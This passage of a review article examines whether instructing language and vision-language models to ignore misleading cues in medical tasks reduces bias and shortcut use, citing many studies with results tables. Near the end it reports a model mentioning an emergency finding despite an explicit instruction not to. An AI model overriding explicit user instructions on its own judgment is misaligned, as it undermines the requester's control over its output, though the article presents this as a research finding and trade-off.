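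One prompt included the instruction "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment." In another condition, the researchers gave no such instruction but removed the name, age and sex from the case. The last two columns below give the ratio of flips that made the woman less urgent to flips that made the man less urgent, so 1 means no lean either way.

| Model | Flips, no instruction | Flips, instruction | Flips, details removed | Lean against women, no instruction | Lean against women, instruction |
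|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Flips nearly tripled in Mistral and nearly quadrupled in GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews conclude that the instruction made these models more sensitive to sex, perhaps by drawing attention to it. Random variation may also explain the increase. With name, age and sex removed, the two cases in a pair should be identical, yet DeepSeek still gave different levels to 11.9 per cent of pairs and Nemotron to 63.5 per cent, presumably because of random variation. The researchers measured that variation directly only in Gemini, which changed its answer on 2 of 499 repeated cases. Mistral's flips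 under the instruction were split almost evenly between women and men, as random ones would be, so the instruction may have made its answers less stable.

The lean is more informative than the flip rate because random flips should cancel out. In DeepSeek, flips against women outnumbered flips against men by 4.4 per cent of all pairs, and the instruction reduced this only to 4.1 per cent. In Gemini, the instruction reduced the lean by about two thirds, from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent, with no loss of agreement with the levels that hospital staff had assigned. With the instruction, GPT-4.1-Nano went from a slight lean against women, 0.5 per cent of pairs, to a lean of 4.2 per cent against men.

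Some models may have little racial or sex bias to suppress. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared treatment advice for the same pain cases across four races and two sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons, which covered 24 model configurations, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The result is firmer for pain ratings than for opioid decisions, where one part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The paper also cites an audit in which six models changed between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of their actions when the same prompt was repeated. A tester who doesn't repeat identical prompts could easily mistake this noise for bias, or a change in the noise for the effect of an instruction.

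Correcting one bias can change another. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote difficult cases from a medical journal so that the same patient appeared with different genders and ethnicities. The clearest trade-off came from fine-tuning rather than an instruction. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on balanced cases shrank its measured gender skew from −0.25 to −0.02 but moved its ethnicity skew from −0.49 to 0.60. The ethnicity skew was already large, so this was more a reversal than a new bias. Accuracy on Black patients went from 2.5 points above accuracy on cases that mentioned no ethnicity to 2.4 points below it.

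The debiasing prompts had mixed effects. One brought GPT-4 Turbo's ethnicity skew close to zero but lowered its accuracy by 3 to 4 points for men, women and patients of unstated gender. A prompt that combined debiasing instructions with step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled Llama 3's gender skew, from −0.20 to −0.39.

### What the model would have answered without the detail

A model told to ignore a patient's sex should give the same answer it would have given without knowing the patient's sex. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how closely models meet this standard in 65 non-clinical scenarios. Each scenario required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. It had a version for every combination of two genders and four races, and one that mentioned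 neither gender nor race.

They recorded the log odds of "yes" and calculated the average distance from the answer to the version without race or gender:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Differences between groups shrank in most respects, so an audit that compared only the groups would have found a partial success. But the instructions also shifted the answers for everyone, usually towards "yes", much as the warning about drug use shifted Llama-70B towards "none". GPT-4.1's answers are often so confident that a large change in log odds may not change the decision, but sometimes the direction of a bias reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured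 men by default and women when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

Like the instruction in the epilepsy study, the worst-performing instruction asked models to reason as if certain facts were absent. Predicting how not knowing something would change a decision seems to be a separate skill from making the decision, and people are bad at it too.

Christian and Mazor found that it worked better to let the model send the question, without the race and gender, to a fresh copy of itself. Giving the model the copy's answer brought its own answer much closer to a decision made without those details. But when told to ignore race and gender, the models called the copy unprompted in only 24 to 30 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of those calls.

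### Sentences that have nothing to do with the patient

A patient's sex or drinking can be relevant to some medical questions, but a relative's pet almost never is. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* that adding irrelevant statements containing medical words lowered the models' accuracy on exam questions by up to 17.9 per cent. Giving the models extra medical training did not solve the problem.

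Hong, Son and colleagues (*EXCISE*, 2026) made the sentences more misleading by writing each one to suggest a particular wrong answer. In one case, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and "teardrop cells" is among the wrong options. They told three small models to ignore irrelevant information, but not which sentence was irrelevant. They also tested their own method, which blocks the model's access to the sentence that most affects its answer if that sentence fits poorly with the rest of the case.

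| Accuracy | No distraction | Distraction | Distraction, told to ignore | Distraction, access blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 59.2% |

The instruction recovered none of the lost accuracy. On two other sets of distracting questions, it changed accuracy by −1.6 to +0.5 points. This is a hard test, because the researchers chose sentences that had strongly misled another model and the three models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

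Reasoning did not always help a model disregard the irrelevant sentence. In the parrot case, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the parrot was a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose the wrong answer. Prompting the models to identify irrelevant details before reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by 0.7 to 5.5 points compared with reasoning alone. It worked better to have a model rewrite the case without the irrelevant material and then answer from that version, which raised accuracy by 2.8 to 15 points over answering directly.

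Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, offer a possible reason why "ignore it" can fail. They put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before simple prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", and the models favoured "Berlin" less strongly. The attention heads (components that move information between words) that look for the relevant fact already gave little attention to the unrelated words. Much of the drop came through other heads, which contributed less from the question itself when the extra sentence was present. The experiment involved no instructions, but if the same happens in a clinical prompt, telling a model to concentrate on the relevant facts may address a part of the process that was already working.

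### Instructions that bring the cue in

An instruction about bias has to mention bias, and that mention can itself affect the answer. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence to medical exam questions, asking models to pay attention to equity. The share of responses that introduced a race, income level or other characteristic absent from the question rose from 0.7 to 33.1 per cent. It rose in all 47 models tested, while an unrelated sentence had no such effect.

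Most of these additions were harmless, true statements about populations. The additions changed the selected answer in only 2.4 per cent of responses, but nearly always to a wrong one. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a woman's thyroid condition until the added sentence mentioned minorities. It then discussed rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose a different disease. These figures may not apply to instructions to ignore race, since the models were asked to consider disparities. But the rates ranged from 14 to 56 per cent depending on how the sentence was worded, and a hospital writing its own instruction could not know in advance whether its wording would produce a high or low rate.

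Some cues also lie in the wording of a note. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, replaced phrases such as "still has 10/10 pain" with wording in which the patient "is insisting" on the pain. All nine leading models they tested recommended less intensive treatment for at least some conditions, and a single stigmatizing sentence was enough to shift the advice. The researchers gave the most affected models a definition of stigmatizing language and had them rewrite the notes neutrally before deciding. This reduced the effect less than extra reasoning did, and neither eliminated it.

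Rewriting worked for the mention of the parrot, which a model can remove without losing anything useful. But a phrase like "has been intermittently noncompliant" contains both a judgment and a fact about missed medication, and the rewritten note has to keep the fact.

### Whether capable models obey

One can reasonably argue that these failures are a problem of weak models. In the epilepsy study, the gaps disappeared or nearly disappeared for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. In the triage study, the lean shrank most for the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, without any loss of accuracy. The distraction experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the sharp rises in triage flips occurred in two small, cheap models. More capable models should be better at the skills needed to follow such an instruction.

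But capability does not explain the whole pattern. The Claude models, Grok 4.1 and Kimi-K2 were contemporaries of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and ran with as much reasoning as their settings allowed, yet they responded inconsistently to the same sentence. GPT-4.1 moved further from its blind answers when told to ignore race and gender, as did the much smaller Qwen model. The equity prompt introduced demographics most often in the leading commercial models, at 49 per cent, perhaps because they follow instructions more readily.

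More reasoning is not a reliable substitute either. It reduced false positives about drug use, and *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* suggests that it may reduce race and sex differences in diagnosis. But in the triage study, a step-by-step prompt lowered all five models' agreement with hospital staff and raised flips in four of them, from 12.0 to 57.5 per cent for DeepSeek. The fifth, Gemini, assigned the highest urgency to 93 per cent of patients. Outside medicine, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version.

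The evidence that capable models can follow an instruction to ignore a detail therefore comes mainly from two models and two epilepsy cases, with some support from a partial improvement in triage. It shows that an instruction can work, and newer models may well follow one more consistently, but it is too limited to predict whether a particular instruction will work in a particular model. A hospital would have to run the paired test on its own system, and repeat it whenever the model or the wording changed. If the detail is easy to remove, like a name or a line about alcohol, deleting it before the model reads the note would usually be simpler.

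## Instructions to ignore cues in medical images

No one seems to have published an experiment on telling a vision-language model to ignore a hospital marker, burned-in text or a chest drain on an X-ray, so the evidence on whether such instructions could have prevented the original failures is indirect. It comes from microscope slides with writing on them, everyday photographs, X-rays with misleading reports, and scans from which software has erased the disease.

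### Pen marks and invented hospital logos

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) found pen marks on 18.1 per cent of slides at five German institutions, and readable text on two thirds of those marked slides. They tested how such writing affected the models Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

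They presented 42 slides with a correct handwritten label, an incorrect one or none, and asked for the tumour's stage, the number of affected lymph nodes or the type of mutation. They added the logo of an invented "National Prostate Cancer Center" or "National Ovarian Cancer Center" to another 30 slides and asked which organ the cancer came from. These logos are the closest published equivalent of a hospital marker on an X-ray.

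The models got every answer wrong when the handwritten label was wrong. With a misleading logo they were right 0 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 43 per cent with no logo. The researchers then repeated every query with an instruction to "focus exclusively on the tissue" and not to let watermarks, labels or other artefacts influence the decision. These are the results for labels and logos together:

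| | Accuracy with right / wrong label, no instruction | Accuracy with right / wrong label, instruction | Share of the label's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96% / 4.2% | 98% / 4.7% | −2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% / 2.8% | 93% / 6.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 91% / 0% | 100% / 0% | −10% |

The last column shows the label's effect, measured as the difference in accuracy between right and wrong labels. The instruction barely reduced this effect, and GPT-4o followed the labels slightly more often when told to disregard them. With wrong labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 14 correct answers out of 216 with the instruction, up from 6 without it.

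The instruction named the cue and the models could read it, so the failure lies mainly in the third premise, that the instruction would reduce reliance on the cue. But the models also had little else to go on. Without a logo, GPT-4o named the right organ 18 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the five options. Ignoring the logos completely would therefore have raised its accuracy on images with misleading logos from 0 to only about 18 per cent.

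These cues differ from the metal token in the pneumonia study. The X-ray network had learned from thousands of films that the token was associated with pneumonia, whereas the invented logos were new to the models, which could use them only by reading the words. A plain "L" in the corner of a film might not affect a general-purpose model. Handwritten labels are also usually right, because a pathologist has already examined the slide, so the models had some reason to rely on them until they were instructed not to.

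Clusmann and colleagues also gave the models a way to flag conflicting inputs. The models flagged wrong labels significantly more often than unlabeled slides only on the mutation task. In an earlier study, the same group added text to images to hide an obvious cancer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when reminded of ethical standards. The researchers suggest that the model may have detected the contradiction in that case because it was blatant, while a pen mark looks like a natural part of a slide.

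All three models are now well out of date, but more recent work outside medicine found a similar result. *GradeTrap* (2026) uses images of documents that show a student's answer and an annotation with a conflicting answer from a classmate, a teacher or an official key. The student's answer is always the one the model gives in a neutral setting. The annotations still shifted the models' answers when the prompt explicitly told the models to ignore them.

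### A general warning about misleading features

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports the most encouraging result for an instruction about images. Its prompt tells the model to describe any misleading features and then answer without relying on them. The images are everyday photographs. In a typical error, a model given a photo of a person walking with ski poles answers that the person is skiing.

The researchers began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

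| Accuracy without / with the warning | Original photographs | Generated images with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% / 41.9% | 42.9% / 58.1% | 80.5% / 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5% / 50.0% | 29.8% / 52.5% | 69.6% / 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% / 51.6% | 41.8% / 56.9% | 70.2% / 72.2% |

GPT-4o's gain on the original photographs is the largest in the table but also the least reliable. Guessing would get 40.7 per cent right, and GPT-4o started far below that because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong, so almost any prompt that changed its answers would have raised its score. The warning raised accuracy by 15 to 23 points on the generated images, which are a fairer test.

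With the warning, the performance gap between ordinary questions and questions about generated images with a misleading feature shrank by roughly half in all three models. This gap only approximates the cue's effect, because the two sets contain different questions. Some of the improvement probably came from making the models write before they answered, since step-by-step reasoning without any warning produced a third to a half of the gain. Still, the warning lowered scores on ordinary questions by at most two points, and nobody had to name the cue.

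Fine-tuning had a larger effect but also a larger drawback. Training on the generated images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on kinds of misleading feature that were not in the training data. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which the researchers take as a sign that part of models' normal accuracy comes from shortcuts.

The warning might help less with medical images than with the photographs. In the photographs, the evidence for the right answer is usually easy to see, and a general-purpose model has been trained on many images of people walking and skiing. A small pneumothorax is much harder to see, whether or not the X-ray also shows a chest drain.

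Asking a model to describe an image before interpreting it has nevertheless helped in at least one medical test. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, for a diagnosis. The model declined to give one only 12 per cent of the time and otherwise defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked it to describe the visible features first, it declined 72 per cent of the time. Accuracy on uncovered lesions also improved, so the prompt did not simply make the model less likely to give a diagnosis.

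MedGemma's built-in image network, when used alone, was on average 10 points more accurate than the full model at naming skin diseases, so the full model evidently did not use all the information it had about the image. A prompt can recover some of that information. But a covered lesion is obvious, and noticing it is much easier than discounting faint traces of the hospital an image came from.

A model can describe an image well and still give a diagnosis that does not follow from the description. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) had MedGemma reason step by step about chest X-rays. Its reasoning contradicted its conclusion on 20 per cent of unaltered X-rays and on 43 per cent of those with simulated patient movement. On X-rays with movement, GPT-4o detected 81 per cent of the diseased cases when it had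 to answer in a fixed format, but only 33 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Rahimiakbar and colleagues likewise found that models could acknowledge a misleading cue and still follow it.

### Trusting the X-ray over the report

In two studies, researchers told models to prioritize a chest X-ray over the text that came with it. Restrepo and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal, as normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the report or the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

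| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and its own report | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Report alone | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Film alone | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Film with an opposite report | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report with an opposite film | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

In the last row, an answer counted as correct if it matched the report, so the high scores mean that the wrong film hardly affected the models' answers. The figures for an opposite report are what we would expect from models that did not use the film. A model that used only the report, and interpreted it with 83 per cent accuracy, would be right 17 per cent of the time when every report pointed to the wrong answer.

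Restrepo and colleagues also prompted the models to prioritise the image over the report. This made no meaningful difference, whether the report or the image was the wrong one.

The report is probably not a shortcut. It is a radiologist's account of the same film, and the dataset's labels were derived from reports, whereas a shortcut is a cue that is not a sign of the disease. GPT-5 was right about the film 67 per cent of the time without the report and 83 per cent of the time from the report. An assistant with no reason to suspect a mix-up should follow the report, and this gave wrong answers here only because the researchers had switched the patients.

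The report acts more like a shortcut if a hospital wants the model to give an independent second reading, because a model that repeats the first reader's opinion adds nothing. Whether or not the hospital wants an independent reading, if the prompt says that the image comes first and the model still follows the report, the instruction has failed, even if relying on the report is sensible.

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, gave two medical models a more explicit instruction. They supplied each chest X-ray with five reports retrieved from a database and told the models that if the text contradicted the image, "you must trust the image and ignore the text". They scored the findings in each answer by F1, which combines the share of reported findings that were correct with the share of true findings that the model reported.

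| Average F1 score | MedGemma-4B | CheXagent-8B |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 63.8% | 65.5% |
| With five reports | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| With five reports, told to trust the image | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| With five reports, attention adjusted | 68.3% | 66.2% |

The instruction slightly lowered one model's score and slightly raised the other's. The last row shows the paper's method, which changes how much weight the model gives internally to the image and to different parts of the text. This method helped both models, so they could do better than they did with the instruction.

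The instruction was hard to carry out because one of the five reports was the correct one for the film. A model that ignored all the text would have lost good evidence, so the models had to recognise which reports conflicted with the image. A model that could read the image well enough to do that reliably would have had less need for the instruction. Both models are also small, and a leading model might do better.

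The leading models did well when given irrelevant reports, even without any instruction to ignore them. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five older reports to each case, including a brain scan, a knee X-ray and a contradictory earlier chest X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Accuracy fell more for weaker models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5.

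An instruction to ignore the old reports could have raised GPT-5's score by about two points at most. However, the stable score is not evidence that GPT-5 looked at the film, because the current report stayed in the prompt throughout and a model could have kept its score by following that report alone.

### Questions that models can answer without the image

A test of whether a model follows an instruction about an image can mislead if the model answers mainly from text. Suppose a tester adds a hospital marker to an image, tells the model to ignore the marker, and sees no change in the answers. The model may have followed the instruction, or it may not have been using the image at all.

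Lotfinia and colleagues tested a medical language model on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays without giving it the images. It answered 55.3 per cent correctly, a higher share than two of the systems that received the X-rays. On questions where the image was necessary, the best vision-language model beat the text-only model by 10.4 per cent in balanced accuracy. Gurram and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues that used 175 multiple-choice questions chosen because they need the image. Without it, four of five models still answered 34 to 38 per cent correctly, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

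One response is to remove shortcuts from a test before using it. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, prompts models to screen each item for visible text, treatment devices, artificial hints, giveaway wording in the answer options and details of the patient's background. For example, it instructs GPT-5.4-mini to transcribe any writing in the image, including captions, labeled arrows and scanner software overlays, and not to infer text from the question.

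A promptable model that cannot reliably ignore a letter on an X-ray may still be able to find it, so that a person or another program can remove it. Such screening could also find chest drains, but asking the model what is visible would not reveal that a view marker is missing. The researchers publish their prompts partly because small changes in wording affect what counts as a shortcut.

### Lesions that are no longer there

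In the erased-lesion experiment of Gurram and colleagues, nine commercial models still reported 41 to 62 per cent of the erased lesions. The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap, which counts a lesion as "denied" if the model answers "absent" or refers the case:

evidence sensitivity gap = share of lesions denied after erasure − share denied after the control edit elsewhere in the image

The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that answers "absent" whenever it detects any editing. A perfect model would have a gap of 1. The nine models ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. The gap measures how much a model depends on something that should affect its answer. A successful instruction to ignore a cue would lower the cue effect, which measures dependence on something irrelevant, without lowering the gap.

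The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 150 of the cases with different prompts and settings, including a cautionary prompt, solved examples, the highest reasoning setting and the highest image resolution. Across all conditions, the models reported between 36.8 and 66.2 per cent of the erased lesions, and no gap exceeded 0.50. These ranges combine all the conditions, so they do not isolate the effect of the cautionary prompt, but they do show that models given that prompt still reported more than a third of the erased lesions.

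That is a worse result than the general warning achieved on everyday photographs. The models here were far stronger, so they probably didn't fail because they were weak at following instructions. A better explanation may be that nobody knew what the models were using instead of the lesion, so users couldn't tell them to ignore it. The question alone did not prompt the reports. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one in 183 cases, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. The models reported findings only when the image showed the right kind of anatomy, perhaps because of the surrounding tissue or an instrument in view.

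The wording of the question may matter more than a warning. In colonoscopy images from which a polyp had been erased, the nine models answered "yes" 27 per cent of the time on average when asked about a polyp, and 52 per cent when asked about any abnormality. The two questions were asked about different sets of images (24 and 59 respectively), and "yes" to the broader question could be correct if the image showed another abnormality. Still, asking about one specific finding takes no extra work and is worth testing properly.

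The headline figures probably overstate the problem, because specialists still saw the finding on 16 of the 36 erased images. The erasures therefore failed the standard the researchers had set in advance, which required that specialists see the finding on none of them. The models reported the finding 65 per cent of the time on those 16 images, compared with 43 per cent on the other 20.

An earlier round with two trainee doctors gave weaker support. On the ten erased images where neither trainee saw a finding, the models reported one 26 per cent of the time (confidence interval 10 to 42 per cent). The models may therefore report a lesion that is truly gone closer to a quarter of the time than half. On unedited images without a lesion, they reported a finding 9 to 31 per cent of the time, and some of those reports may have been correct.

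### A model trained on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues then tried to change the behaviour by training. They produced MedScope-4B by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on images with erased lesions, control edits and no lesions. In the main test, MedScope-4B reported no lesion in 90.4 per cent of cases where the lesion had been erased and 14.6 per cent of cases where a control edit had left it intact, a gap of 0.758. It still recognised about as many real lesions as the commercial models. After the first stage of training, the gap averaged 0.74 in models trained with the edited images and 0.28 in otherwise similar models trained without them.

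The improvement did not carry over fully to other data. A later version, MedScope-4B-N, also trained on ordinary unedited images:

| | MedScope-4B | MedScope-4B-N | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: erased lesions reported | 9.6% | 9.1% | 41.1% |
| Main test: lesion images correct | 84.9% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| Four further datasets: erased lesions reported | 8.3% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Four further datasets: lesion images correct | 47.6% | 60.7% | 74.1% |
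| Unedited colonoscopy pairs from a new hospital: gap | 0.422 | 0.612 | 0.526 |

On the further datasets, MedScope-4B avoided reporting erased lesions partly by missing real ones. In one test, it answered "absent" for all 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax. Its first training stage had included only four images of a pneumothorax, and the answer was "absent" in 80 per cent of the chest X-ray examples that mentioned the condition. The model may have learned to associate the word "pneumothorax" with "absent", in which case the attempt to remove old shortcuts created a new one. After the researchers added X-rays from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without to the training data, the retrained model found 53 of the 100 cases and gave 5 false alarms on 100 healthy X-rays.

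The last row of the table uses pairs of real frames from the same colonoscopy clip, one with a polyp and one without, so there are no traces of editing to reveal the answer. The gap here is the share of polyp-free frames in which the model denied there was a polyp, minus the share of polyp frames in which it did so. In an earlier test of this kind, with 103 pairs from four other centres, MedScope-4B's gap was 0.243, the same as before training. Training had apparently taught it to detect that a lesion had been erased but had not made it better at detecting whether one was there.

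Adding unedited frames to the training data did improve performance on unedited images. MedScope-4B-N beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at the new hospital, though its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. The researchers designed MedScope-4B-N after seeing the first model's failures, so the result needs repeating. Other training methods target the same weakness. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes one that penalises answers that stay the same when the image changes.

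## What is lost when a model ignores a cue

Training MedScope-4B to stop reporting erased lesions also made it miss some real ones. Telling a model to ignore a cue could similarly make it disregard valid evidence, which is why the fourth premise requires that the model keep using such evidence. Many cues that are shortcuts for one medical question are valid evidence for another question about the same patient, or for a similar question a day later.

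### One cue, different questions

The classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied did worst on pneumothoraces without a chest drain. On a first X-ray, before any treatment, the lack of a drain is no evidence about whether there is air around the lung, so a model should give it no weight. The day after a drain is inserted, a doctor may order another X-ray to see whether the lung has re-expanded. The drain now matters, because a badly placed one may explain why the lung is still collapsed.

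Hospitals take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too unstable to travel, so a portable film suggests a sicker patient. This helps a ward doctor judge how likely the patient is to deteriorate. A model should ignore it when a radiologist wants an independent opinion on whether a shadow is pneumonia, because the radiologist already knows where the patient was. A portable film would also stop indicating severity if the hospital began X-raying everyone at the bedside.

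A harder case, involving asthma, comes from patient records rather than images. In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

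Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used a model's prediction of low risk to decide whom to send home would have turned away patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the model estimated patients' chances of survival with usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know their chances without it. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but they differed for asthmatic patients. Consistent with this, Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on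 treatment.

| Cue | When it should count | When it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, or the lack of one | After treatment, to judge whether the treatment is working | Before treatment, to detect a pneumothorax |
| Portable film | On the ward, to estimate the risk of deterioration | During the reading, to judge whether a shadow is pneumonia |
| Asthma as a sign of lower risk | After admission, to predict survival with usual care | Before admission, to decide who can safely go home |

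### Why ignoring asthma would not be enough

Suppose that 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care, that 25 per cent would die if sent home, and that the death rate among all pneumonia patients is 11 per cent. (Only the last figure is close to the real data.) A hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 15 per cent. For an otherwise average patient with asthma, a model that uses asthma as it did in training predicts 5 per cent, and a model that ignores asthma predicts about 11 per cent, so the hospital sends the patient home in both cases. It would make the right decision only if the model treated asthma as increasing the risk of death.

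Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by either removing asthma or changing its effect so that it raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and calls it conservative because their risk should arguably be higher. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), retraining the model with the missing information about treatment would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk without a manual edit.

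A user of a promptable model could instead ask for the risk of death if the patient goes home without hospital care. A general-purpose model was probably trained on text saying that asthma makes lung infections more dangerous, so it might well answer correctly. As with the algorithm that predicted medical costs, this request would change what the model predicts rather than suppress a cue.

An instruction to ignore asthma would also not have corrected similar patterns. The 1990s team rejected its most accurate models, neural networks, partly because nobody could tell what else they had learned. The networks might have learned to predict a lower risk of death for pregnant women, if those women also received more aggressive treatment. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the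 predicted risk, and they suspected that more aggressive treatment was again the cause.

### Doctors' decisions as evidence

Caruana and colleagues' model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. Doctors seem to skip the test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result reflects some of the doctor's judgment. An instruction to ignore which tests the doctor ordered would discard that information. The cue is valid once a doctor has examined the patient, but it would no longer be informative if the hospital tested everyone.

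Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such cues. They point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, and a pathologist wants to know where on the body a biopsy came from. They see no reason why a model that can infer these things shouldn't use them. They warn that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could be disastrous for accuracy, because nearly everything in a medical record depends on local practice.

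They don't measure this loss, but the hip fracture model suggests it can be large. Once Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on these cues, the model did no better than guessing. But if a model keeps the cues, a clinician who also considers them may count them twice, a risk the same study simulated.

Whether a model should ignore a cue can also depend on when the cue appears. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from records that include the start of antibiotics. The antibiotics are good evidence of sepsis, but by the time they appear in the record, a doctor already suspects it. A model meant to give early warning should ignore them, but a model that counts past cases for a hospital's statistics should use them.

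### Findings left out of the report

An instruction that narrows a model's attention can cause it to leave out something important. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air puts pressure on the heart and lungs. Four models received each case with three instructions. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned it.

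The work-up result is more troubling, because a doctor might easily make that request without meaning to exclude an emergency. The models completed the requested work-up in 91 per cent of cases, so their responses were not generally poor.

Stronger models varied widely in how often they mentioned the dangerous finding. On 24 of the cases, GPT-5 never mentioned it under either narrow instruction, although many of its responses were empty and only 9 comparisons remained for the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83 to 96 per cent of the time. Opus still mentioned it in 96 per cent of cases when it was told not to mention any other finding and that doing so would count as a failure. That protects patients in this test, but Opus had to disobey an explicit instruction to do it.

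This experiment measures whether a model omits a finding from its report, not whether it relies on that finding. A model might have considered the pneumothorax when it recommended a scan of the nodule, but not mentioned it. To measure reliance, Shin would have had to remove the pneumothorax from the case and check whether the advice about the nodule changed. A model told to report only the nodule is also following instructions when it leaves out everything else. The result is still relevant to the fourth premise because, either way, a doctor who reads the report doesn't learn of the pneumothorax from it. A model told to ignore chest drains might likewise fail to report that one had slipped, though Shin's instructions specified what to report rather than a cue to ignore.

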